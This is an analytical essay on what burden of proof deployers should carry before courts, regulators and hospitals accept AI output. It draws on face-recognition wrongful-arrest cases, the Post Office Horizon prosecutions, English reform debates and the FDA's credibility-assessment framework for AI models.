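# What a deployer should have to show before an institution accepts AI output

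## Who offers AI output, who relies on it and what proof means

Courts, hospitals, regulators and government agencies increasingly receive conclusions from AI systems, such as a name for a face on a security camera or a reading of a scan, and must decide whether they are reliable enough to act on. An institution can accept such output until somebody proves it wrong, or it can require whoever offers the output to prove first that it is fit for the purpose. Courts already require this proof from parties who call expert witnesses, and regulators require it from companies that want to sell a medical device or certify an aircraft.

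Suppose a police technician runs a still from a security camera through a face-matching program and presents the resulting name in court. The defence lawyer asks how the program arrived at that name and how often it is wrong, and the technician does not know. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes almost exactly this witness, who only "pressed the button" and could not explain what the program does. Furman chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules for US federal courts, and the committee worries that such a witness could introduce a machine's opinion without anyone vouching for it.

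A Florida prosecution came close to the committee's hypothetical example. In September 2015 an undercover detective in Jacksonville photographed a man selling drugs, using an old mobile phone held to his ear as if he were on a call. The pictures were blurred and taken at an angle. A crime analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran one of them through a face-recognition system called FACES, which returned several possible matches, none with more than one star of confidence. She forwarded only the first, a booking photograph of Willie Lynch, together with his criminal record. Lynch was sentenced to eight years in prison and appealed, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and four other groups. Their *Amici Curiae Brief* (2019) describes the case record, which shows that the analyst did not know how the algorithm worked or how many stars a match could earn.

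Lynch's case differs from the technician's because the state used the match as a lead and didn't need it as proof. At trial it relied on officers who testified that they recognised him, as the ACLU noted in a separate commentary. According to the brief, the prosecutor doubted that the system was reliable enough to meet the standard for trial evidence.

### Developer, deployer and receiving institution

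The *developer* is the organisation that built the AI system or the model inside it. For Lynch's search, the developer was MorphoTrust, according to Government Technology's *A Florida Drug Case Could Set Precedent for Facial Recognition in Policing*. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that uses the system and offers its output to someone else, here the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The *receiving institution* decides whether to rely on the output. For the technician's printout, this is the court. The *showing* is the evidence and argument the deployer puts forward to prove that the output is fit to rely on.

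In practice, the roles are less neatly divided. A different agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, ran FACES and opened it to police forces across Florida. One organisation can also hold two roles in turn. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest on an accusation of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only Dillon's side, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran face searches for the police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach, and a Jacksonville Beach officer based a warrant application on a match. The Jacksonville Beach police were the receiving institution when they got the match and became the deployer when they took it to a magistrate.

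People at the end of such a chain know so little about the system because they did not build it, and often their employer did not buy it. According to the complaint, at least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022. Dillon's lawyers also allege that its training materials leave users to decide whether faces match, without setting a minimum image quality or a procedure for deciding.

Developers may decline to vouch for the use a deployer makes of their output. Clearview AI, which sells police a search across billions of photographs taken from the internet, warns on its results that they are investigative leads and need independent verification. According to The Record, Clearview also states in its reports that the findings are not "intended or permitted" as admissible evidence. A detective in Cleveland received Clearview results with at least eight candidates, then applied for a warrant to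 search the home of Qeyeon Tolbert. In the affidavit, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies, and did not mention the face search. The trial court suppressed the evidence and the state appealed. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), written in support of Tolbert, describes the case. Clearview had never claimed to identify anyone, so even good results from its own tests would not have supported the detective's claim without further argument from the police.

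### Burdens and standards of proof

"Burden of proof" has historically covered two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for a court to consider a question. A party that fails to meet it loses the point before anyone weighs the evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

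Exactly balanced evidence does arise in real cases. The U.S. Supreme Court considered two in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. In a separate claim, the widow of Michael Santoro argued that an injury at work had disabled her husband and caused his death; he had died of cancer shortly after the injury. In each case the Department of Labor's reviewers treated the evidence on the two sides as equally strong. The claimants won because the Department followed a "true doubt" rule, which decided ties in favor of the person seeking benefits. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. The majority held that a federal statute places the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order, which here meant the claimants. When the widow's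 claim went back to the Department, the judge found the evidence at best evenly balanced, and she lost.

The same thing can happen with an AI system. A deployer offers a test in which the program did well, the other side offers an equally careful test in which it did badly on blurred pictures, and the judge cannot tell which test to rely on. On the same evidence, the judge excludes the output if the deployer has the burden of persuasion and admits it if the objector does.

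How firmly a party must establish a point is a further matter, the *standard of proof*. US law has several:

- *Evidence sufficient to support a finding* asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the point. A judge typically applies it when deciding whether to let a jury consider something.
- *Preponderance of the evidence* means more likely than not, and is the ordinary standard in civil cases.
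- *Clear and convincing evidence* is stricter, and courts keep it for certain serious civil matters.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for a criminal conviction.

An arrest requires only *probable cause*, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime, which is less than a preponderance.

Each standard applies to a particular question, so several can apply in one case. A federal judge uses the preponderance standard to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit, even in a criminal trial, where the jury can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A draft rule on deepfakes, which Furman reported in May 2026 and his committee was still studying, combines both duties and two of the standards. A party who calls a recording an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence sufficient to support that finding. If they did, the party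 offering the recording would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be that a system is reliable. The institution must separately decide how low the error rate has to be. Under a preponderance ("more likely than not") standard, the deployer must show that the system is probably reliable. Showing that it gives the right answer 51% of the time would not be enough, because a program with that accuracy is not reliable for any purpose a court would care about.

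### Accuracy on average and correctness in one case

Testers usually find an error rate through *validation*, which means running the system on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right for its intended use. They need to count two kinds of mistake separately. A *false positive* is a match or diagnosis where there is none. A *false negative* is a failure to return a culprit's photograph that is in the database, or to detect a tumour that is on the scan. Most systems have a threshold that can be adjusted to reduce one kind of mistake, but doing so increases the other. If the similarity score required for a match is lowered, the program misses fewer culprits but returns more innocent people. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many mistakes of each kind a system makes, and the two kinds rarely do equal harm or affect the same person.

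A program with a very low average error rate can still produce a result that is probably wrong. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, and it searches 38.5 million photographs, about the number that FACES held in 2022, each of a different person. On average, it will return 38 or 39 strangers. If it also finds the culprit, about 39 in 40 of the people on its list are innocent, and if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

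Ranking the list improves the odds because a true match tends to score high, but the analyst in Lynch's case explained that the best match may be further down. A former Detroit police chief, quoted by the ACLU, guessed in 2020 that officers who used the technology by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. He based that figure on experience rather than a test, but the arithmetic above shows that a rate that high is possible even when the software makes very few errors per comparison.

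The score printed beside a match can be misread in the same way. It measures how similar two images are after the software has converted them to numbers. A score of 93% therefore does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, as Dillon's lawyers point out in the ACLU complaint. To turn the score into a probability, someone would need to know how often matches with that score are right when pictures of that quality are searched against that database. Lynch's picture was blurred and taken from the side, so a court would have learned little about the reliability of a match to it from tests on well-lit, front-facing portraits.

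People who disagree about face recognition are sometimes answering different questions. In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, Rege draws on his experience as an expert witness at a Minnesota hearing and argues that the technology has matured into a well-established field. A Minnesota trial court wrote in 2024, in *State v. Archambault*, that the algorithm before it was "designed to produce possibilities". Both can be right, because Rege is describing the field and the court was describing the output of a single search. Rege too would treat a match as an investigative tool and not as a "smoking gun".

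Turning a possibility into a conclusion about one person requires evidence that does not depend on the program. According to Dillon's lawyers, a query of licence-plate records indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident, and the officer left this out of the warrant application. The officer did show a witness Dillon's photograph among others, but such a line-up is a poor second source because the program picks out people who resemble the culprit. An innocent man it selects is likely to be the closest likeness in the line-up, so a witness who points to him may only be repeating the program's mistake.

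A federal judge in Kentucky has given this distinction legal force. Police there had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest that rests only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead but does not decide it. The lack of corroboration is central to the case, and a better average error rate would not have corroborated the match.

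### Whom courts and regulators ask for proof

A court decides whether a judge or jury may consider a piece of evidence in one dispute. The party offering the evidence must show that it is admissible. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the test for expert testimony, and a proposed Rule 707, still a draft in May 2026, would apply the same test to AI output offered without an expert witness.

A medical regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated use. The manufacturer has to make the case, often by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route is called clearance.

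An aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether the design of an aircraft or a piece of equipment meets its safety standards. The applicant, normally the company responsible for the design, must show that the design meets those standards. The authority expects more evidence for software with a higher assurance level, a grade based on how serious a failure would be.

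So two of the three question the maker, which limits what other institutions can borrow from them. The maker knows the system best and can afford to test it, but it also chooses which uses to claim. A hospital that buys cleared scan-reading software has not had to prove to the regulator that it works on the hospital's own patients and scanners. The Cleveland detective used a search result for a purpose the developer had disclaimed. Courts question the user, who is the one asking to be believed. But that user may be a technician who has never seen a test of the program and whose employer has no contract requiring the developer to provide one.

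## Who should carry the burden, and how heavy it should be

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly, so a prosecutor who relies on its output does not have to prove that it was until the defence produces evidence that gives the court a reason to doubt it.

The law once put the burden on whoever offered a computer document as evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required them to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents, and that there was no reason to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without a replacement, and a presumption that computers had been working properly took over in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated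 by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Commission said courts would presume "mechanical instruments" to have been in order and made clear that this included computers, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies.

Section 69 had been a weak safeguard. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills. It held that the witness had to be familiar with how the computer operated but need not be an expert. A prosecutor could therefore meet the burden with a witness who knew little more than the technician who had only pressed the button.

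### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. When the cash fell short of that figure, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft or false accounting. Some of the shortfalls came from faults in Horizon, and courts convicted hundreds of people on false figures.

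Defendants needed records of Horizon's faults to cast doubt on it, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held those records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more information about the system before her trial in 2010. A Fujitsu engineer defended Horizon for the prosecution, the jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by leaving the accused to show that no money was missing.

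How much the presumption itself contributed to the scandal may never be clear. The news site Post Office Scandal said in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that it knew of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. Some people who answered the Ministry's call for evidence blamed prosecutors for withholding information more than they blamed the software. In Misra's trial, which partly supports them, the prosecution did call a witness to vouch for Horizon, so a formal duty to prove that it worked might have changed little if the same witness could have met it. The presumption does harm less visibly, because a judge who starts from it has no reason to ask for the fault records, and a defendant who has never seen them struggles to give the judge a reason.

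### Reform since the 2025 call for evidence

The Ministry asked for views between January and April 2025 on whether to change the rule. It proposed that a new rule cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to speed up reform in February 2026 with an amendment that would have reinstated section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), on the website Parallel Parliament, reproduces her speech. She withdrew the amendment and proposed a milder one in March. Under it, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

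The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, opposed this too, as Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026) records. She cited an estimate that prosecutors rely on some computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases, and warned that having to prove its reliability in all of them could quickly bring the system down. She offered instead to ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee for rules requiring more disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

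On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken, and considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft looks narrower than what Levitt had offered, since the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes rules to encourage compliance with conditions already in statute. One of these, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person fed into a machine was accurate, but leaves in place the presumption that the machine was properly set. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged, and the presumption still applies.

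Levitt explained that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must satisfy the court beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. The defendant therefore has only a burden of production. When Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a defendant could make a case without access to the system, Levitt replied that the burden of proof would "sort that out". It can't, because the prosecution has to prove accuracy only after the defendant has found an issue to raise.

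Both English rules concern whether the computer was operating properly, but an AI face-matching program can operate exactly as its developer intended and still identify the wrong person. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for probabilistic systems like this. A court needs to know how often such a system's output is right, and someone has to test the system to find out.

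### Why the deployer should run the test

The deployer has the system, or a contract with someone who does, and can test it on cases with known answers. A defendant usually sees only one output. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* likewise argues that the evidence needed to rebut the English presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system.

Cost is another reason to put the burden on the deployer, who can spread the cost of one test over every use of a system, whereas each objector would have to pay for a separate test. The Post Office sued one sub-postmaster, Lee Castleton, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He represented himself, lost, and was billed £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs. Nobody in his position could also have paid for an expert examination of Horizon.

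The deployer also chooses to use the system and gains from it, by handling more cases or employing fewer people. If outsiders suffer from the errors, the deployer has little financial reason to look for them. The developer may not take responsibility for its product either. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby quotes the terms of CrowdStrike, a security company whose software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. The terms provided the software "as-is" and without any warranty. Thimbleby finds it incredible that courts presume software to be reliable when its makers refuse to take responsibility for it. A deployer that knows it will have to prove reliability has a reason to ask for better terms before it buys.

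These arguments are much weaker when the party offering the output did not choose the system. Levitt gave the example of a rape prosecution that relies on social media messages between the defendant and the complainant. Most of the platforms are based abroad, and the police cannot compel them to certify that their computers were working. The prosecutor did not pick the platform and knows no more about it than the defence does. By contrast, a police force that buys a face-matching program could have made test results a condition of the purchase.

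### Proposals to require proof before use

Some scholars would have a regulator demand the proof before any dispute arises, usually on the model of medicines. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

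Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed a similar agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits and criminal law would handle complex algorithms poorly, because it is hard to trace a harm to an algorithm and then to a responsible person. His agency would classify algorithms, set standards and require disclosure. It would require approval before sale only for opaque algorithms whose failures could be dangerous, so most software would not need approval.

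Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would make high-risk AI unlawful by default and license a system only if its developer showed that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction. They regard the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at such a scheme and want it to cover more systems and make the justifications more public. Appropriateness is the most ambitious requirement. A program that infers job applicants' personalities from their faces might give consistent results and still be refused a licence because nobody can justify using it to hire people.

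In testimony on draft Rule 707, published in US Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), former general counsel Thomas Allman proposed that courts presume black-box evidence inadmissible if it lacks reliability, unless there is good cause to admit it. This is close to the reverse of the English presumption.

The burden of obtaining Tutt's approval or Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would fall mainly on the developer. Deployers could then start from evidence that a regulator had already examined, but they would still have to show that their own use matches the one the regulator approved.

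### Objections

Institutions seldom put human judgment to the same test. Courts hear police officers say that they recognise a man in a photograph, as they did at Willie Lynch's trial, without asking how often those officers are wrong. An institution that rejects a program with a 5% error rate and keeps relying on people who err 10% of the time makes more mistakes than it needs to. So the deployer should compare the system with the practice it would replace, not with perfection, wherever someone has measured that practice. But an institution's failure to test people doesn't justify accepting untested software. A lawyer can cross-examine an officer about the light and the angle. An officer's bad judgment also affects only that officer's cases, while Horizon's faults could produce false shortfalls in any branch that used it.

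Small deployers may be unable to pay for proof. A rural clinic or a three-person law firm cannot run a trial on thousands of cases, but it can share one with other deployers. A single good study of how well Florida's FACES system worked on security-camera pictures would have given each police force using it much of the evidence it needed. An institution can also ask for less evidence when less is at stake. Even then, large organisations can pay a fixed cost of proof more easily, and some small ones will go without a useful tool. Otherwise, the cost falls on the people hurt by the errors, who usually have even less money.

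Ministers have mostly objected that a change would slow the courts. Kidron read out warnings to that effect from two former ministers, one from each main party, and called them almost identical. She replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), that evidence so pervasive cannot be allowed to "remain above the law". Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from Levitt about other countries. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that none of their criminal courts had ground to a halt. Levitt answered that the comparisons needed more work, so they are weak evidence.

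The better reply to the ministers is that a burden on AI output need not cover 90% of criminal cases. It can apply only where software generated the conclusion, as the Ministry suggested in 2025, and where that conclusion could decide an issue, as Levitt suggested in 2026. A deployer could also show once that a system works for a given use, and rely on the same evidence in later cases until something changes. The objection about delay is harder to answer in medicine. While a hospital waits for evidence about a program, a patient may die of a tumour that the program would have found. The hospital has to weigh that loss against the harm that a bad program would do.

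The deployer also rarely sees the developer's source code or training examples, but it doesn't need either to measure how often a system is right. A black-box study scores the system's answers on cases where the correct answer is known, without examining how the system reached them. The deployer does need permission to test, notice of changes and a list of known faults, all of which it can ask for in the contract. If no developer will agree, the deployer may have to do without the system. This is a serious loss, but without the rule the missing information becomes a problem for a defendant or patient who has no contract with the developer.

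### How sure the institution should be

A short calculation shows how heavy the burden should be. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is fit for the proposed use. Let C1 be the cost of accepting an unfit system and C2 the cost of refusing a fit one. An institution that accepts loses C1 if the system turns out to be unfit, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C1. An institution that refuses loses C2 if the system was fit, so its expected loss is *p* × C2. Accepting is the better choice when

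(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, which rearranges to ***p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)**.

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to verdicts in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

If accepting an unfit system is as bad as refusing a fit one, a ratio of 1:1, the threshold is 1/2. The institution should then accept a system that is more likely than not to be fit, which is the preponderance standard. If accepting an unfit system is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a system is fit. At 1:1, the expected loss is 0.2 from accepting and 0.8 from refusing, so the institution should accept. At 9:1, the expected loss from accepting rises to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 while the loss from refusing stays at 0.8, so it should refuse.

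The ratio can also favour the deployer. If refusing a fit system would do nine times as much harm as accepting an unfit one, the threshold falls to 1/10. This might be true of a program that alerts doctors to possible strokes at night in a hospital where nobody would otherwise read the scans until morning. The objection about delay is strongest in such a case, and the lower threshold fully accounts for it.

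The formula omits the option of asking for more evidence. In the 9:1 example, refusing has an expected loss of 0.8. A perfect test would remove that loss, because the institution would accept the system if it was fit and refuse it otherwise. The test is worth running if its expense and delay together amount to less than 0.8 on the same scale. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but asking for more evidence is often better than accepting or refusing immediately.

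It also treats fitness as all or nothing. A face-matching program may be fit for passport photographs and unfit for blurred stills, in which case the institution should accept it only for passport photographs.

The costs are hard to estimate, and C1 is easy to set too low. It has to include every wrong decision the system will cause before someone notices, and some of these take decades to undo. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 that a postmistress in Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, had received the letter overturning her conviction that weekend. Adding up the costs also hides who bears them. The Post Office kept whatever savings Horizon brought, while sub-postmasters went to prison. Someone who thinks no saving can justify convicting an innocent person will reject the calculation altogether, or set C1 so high that only near-certainty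 is enough.

Finally, the formula takes *p* as given, so it does not determine who should produce the evidence for it. If nobody has tested the system, *p* is a guess, and a confident deployer and a suspicious defendant will guess differently. Placing the burden on the deployer, the party that can test the system, gives it a reason to do so.

### Presumptions after harm

Legislators can also help people who sue after a product has hurt them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes each easier to prove.

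If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

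The English presumption does not come with an order to disclose. Under a similar rule, a sub-postmaster who could make a plausible case that Horizon was at fault would have had a way to get the fault records before having to prove anything.

The directive cannot replace proof in advance. It applies mainly to manufacturers, and a deployer is liable as one only in special circumstances, such as when it substantially modifies the product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data files, but not a wrongful arrest or a refused benefit by itself. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, including claims against those who use it, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

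The directive gives manufacturers a reason to test their systems and keep the results, since a court may hold missing evidence against them. But a claimant can sue only after the damage has happened and after learning that an AI system was involved. In Qeyeon Tolbert's case, for example, the warrant application did not mention the face search.

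## Stating what the output will be used for and what an error would cost

Before proving that a system is reliable, a deployer must say what its output will be used for. The Jacksonville analyst's face match gave detectives a name to check. Offering the same match to a jury as proof of identity would require much stronger evidence of reliability, even though the program and the photograph would be the same.

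*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a method for making such claims specific enough to test. It is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The deployer is the company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, and the receiving institution is the FDA. The sponsor has to establish the model's *credibility*, meaning evidence-based trust in its performance for a particular use. The guidance doesn't cover AI that searches for new drugs or only makes a company's internal work more efficient.

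The method has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

### The question and the context of use

The *question of interest* is the question or decision the model is meant to help with. The *context of use* is the specific role and scope of the AI output in answering it. The FDA illustrates both with two hypothetical drugs.

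Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. In a new trial, the sponsor wants to send low-risk participants home instead. An AI model would predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and that prediction alone would determine who goes home.

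Drug B is an injection sold in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The question is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?" Before releasing a batch, staff also measure the volume in a representative sample of its vials, so the manufacturer does not rely on the model alone.

A context-of-use statement has to describe what the model predicts, what people will do with the output and whether other information will help answer the question. The next step depends on this last item, which sponsors might be tempted to leave out because it is not about the model.

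### Model influence and decision consequence

*Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the model's output compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision would cause. The FDA combines the two into *model risk*, the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision that does harm. Model risk is therefore low when nobody relies on the model, even if it is badly built.

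The sponsor rates influence and consequence separately. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) describes decision consequence as "model-independent", meaning that the sponsor asks what would happen if the decision were wrong, whether or not a model was involved. The FDA recommends considering how likely and how severe the harm would be.

For Drug A, the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction where nobody can treat it, and the decision relies on no evidence besides the model's prediction. For Drug B, the consequence is also high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer's own measurements reduce the model's influence to low, so the model risk is medium.

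The sponsor of Drug A could similarly reduce the model's influence by having a doctor also examine each participant six hours after the dose, and sending home only those whom both the doctor and the model considered low-risk. The consequence of a wrong decision would still be high, but the decision would no longer rest on the model alone.

Other evidence reduces the model's influence only if it can catch the model's mistakes, and the FDA's rating for Drug B seems too lenient in this respect. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, staff measure 50 of them, and the model no longer detects underfilled vials. If a faulty pump has underfilled one vial in ten, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99%. If only ten vials in the batch are underfilled, the chance is about 5%. The sample therefore protects patients well against a widespread fault, but the model is almost the only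 check against a rare one.

The ratings also leave out some of the harm that errors cause. The FDA's account of Drug A covers only the participant wrongly sent home. An error by the model can also keep a low-risk participant in hospital for a day, which is much less harmful but may happen far more often. A deployer should state the harm from both mistakes, because it has to choose a balance between them. The FDA's risk matrix also omits the harm of refusing a good model, although the agency weighs benefits against risks when it judges the drug.

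Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, apply the steps to a realistic case. Their model uses data from past patients to predict how each trial participant would fare in the control group. Adjusting the results for these predictions removes some of the random variation between participants, so a smaller trial can detect the same effect. The question of interest is whether the smaller trial still has adequate *power*, the probability of detecting an effect that is real. They rate the model's influence from low to high, depending on how many participants the sponsor cuts.

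The four authors rate the decision consequence as low, because a trial with too little power is still valid and safe and the sponsor bears the risk that it fails. That rating is debatable, since they acknowledge that a wrong answer could keep an effective treatment from being approved, which would also hurt the patients who needed it. Three of them work for Unlearn.AI, which has a commercial interest in the method. Any sponsor has a similar reason to rate its own risk as low, so the receiving institution should check the rating before it looks at any test results.

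The same model can need far more evidence in a different role. In the trial above, most of the evidence still comes from real patients in a control group. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) says that the model's influence and the consequence of an error would both be high if the sponsor replaced those patients with predicted ones to support a conclusion about the drug. The assurance levels of aviation software also depend on the consequence of an error. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risk of medical devices that use generative AI.

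### From the plan to a decision

The FDA expects more detail in the plan as model risk rises, and the acceptance criteria should be stricter too. The agency may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may want a full account of the model's design, its training data and how the sponsor will test it.

The test cases must be independent of the cases used to build the model, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. The sponsor has to explain how well the test cases match the intended use, and describe the method that supplied the correct answers and how well that method performs. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values given the size of the test. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The FDA gives no numerical pass mark, so each sponsor has to propose one and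 defend it.

The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. The report on the results must describe every deviation from the plan. A sponsor that drops difficult cases or lowers the acceptance threshold after seeing the results can make almost any model pass, and the FDA can detect this only by comparing the report with the original plan.

The evidence may turn out to be too weak for the model risk. The FDA lists five possible outcomes, illustrated here with invented remedies for Drug A:

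- **Add other evidence**, which lowers the model's influence. The sponsor could require the doctor's examination as well.
- **Test more rigorously or add development data.** The sponsor could collect more cases of the reaction, which are probably scarce.
- **Introduce controls that reduce the risk.** Participants at home could wear a monitor that alerts a nurse.
- **Change the modelling approach.**
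- **Reject or revise the context of use.** The sponsor could use the model only for participants under 50.

Revising the context of use is the easiest of these options to abuse. If the sponsor chose participants under 50 because the model did well on them in the failed test, the good result may be luck. The sponsor would need new test cases from that group to find out.

### From physics-based models to learned ones

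The FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for the verification and validation (V&V) of computer models of medical devices. ASME wrote it with physics-based models in mind, such as simulations of how a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, bends and wears inside the body.

*Verification* checks that the software solves its equations correctly. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* explains that engineers can run the code on benchmark problems with known solutions and estimate the errors from rounding or from dividing a continuous object into small pieces. *Validation* compares the software's results with real measurements. According to *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, the standard also covers *applicability*,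 which includes whether the validation is relevant to the context of use.

Verification proves much less for a learned model than for a physics-based one. The software can carry out every calculation correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the model's rules came from examples and nobody can check them against a law of physics. The laws of mechanics give an engineer some reason to trust a stent model on a slightly different stent, but a sponsor has no comparable reason to trust a learned model on patients unlike those in its training data. The FDA therefore asks many questions about where the data came from, who labelled it and whether any test cases were also used in development.

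A learned model may become less accurate when its inputs change. *From the digital twins in healthcare to the Virtual Human Twin* (2023) explains that V&V 40 allows a single assessment of a model built on scientific knowledge, while most experts favour continued monitoring of models learned from data. The FDA recommends this monitoring for models that stay in use, such as one that checks vials on a production line.

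Vague claims about models predate the FDA's AI guidance. The agency's 2023 final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, covers physics-based and mechanistic models. In a commentary of the same name on the earlier draft, Lenz (2022) quoted the FDA's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for considering a model credible in its context of use.

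### Criticism and experience since 2025

The FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, supported the general approach but asked how the FDA would evaluate systems that combine several models. The Critical Path Institute asked how the guidance applies to generative AI and requested a clearer risk matrix. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that the draft's examples concern harm to patients, while other passages seem to include harm to the quality of the evidence.

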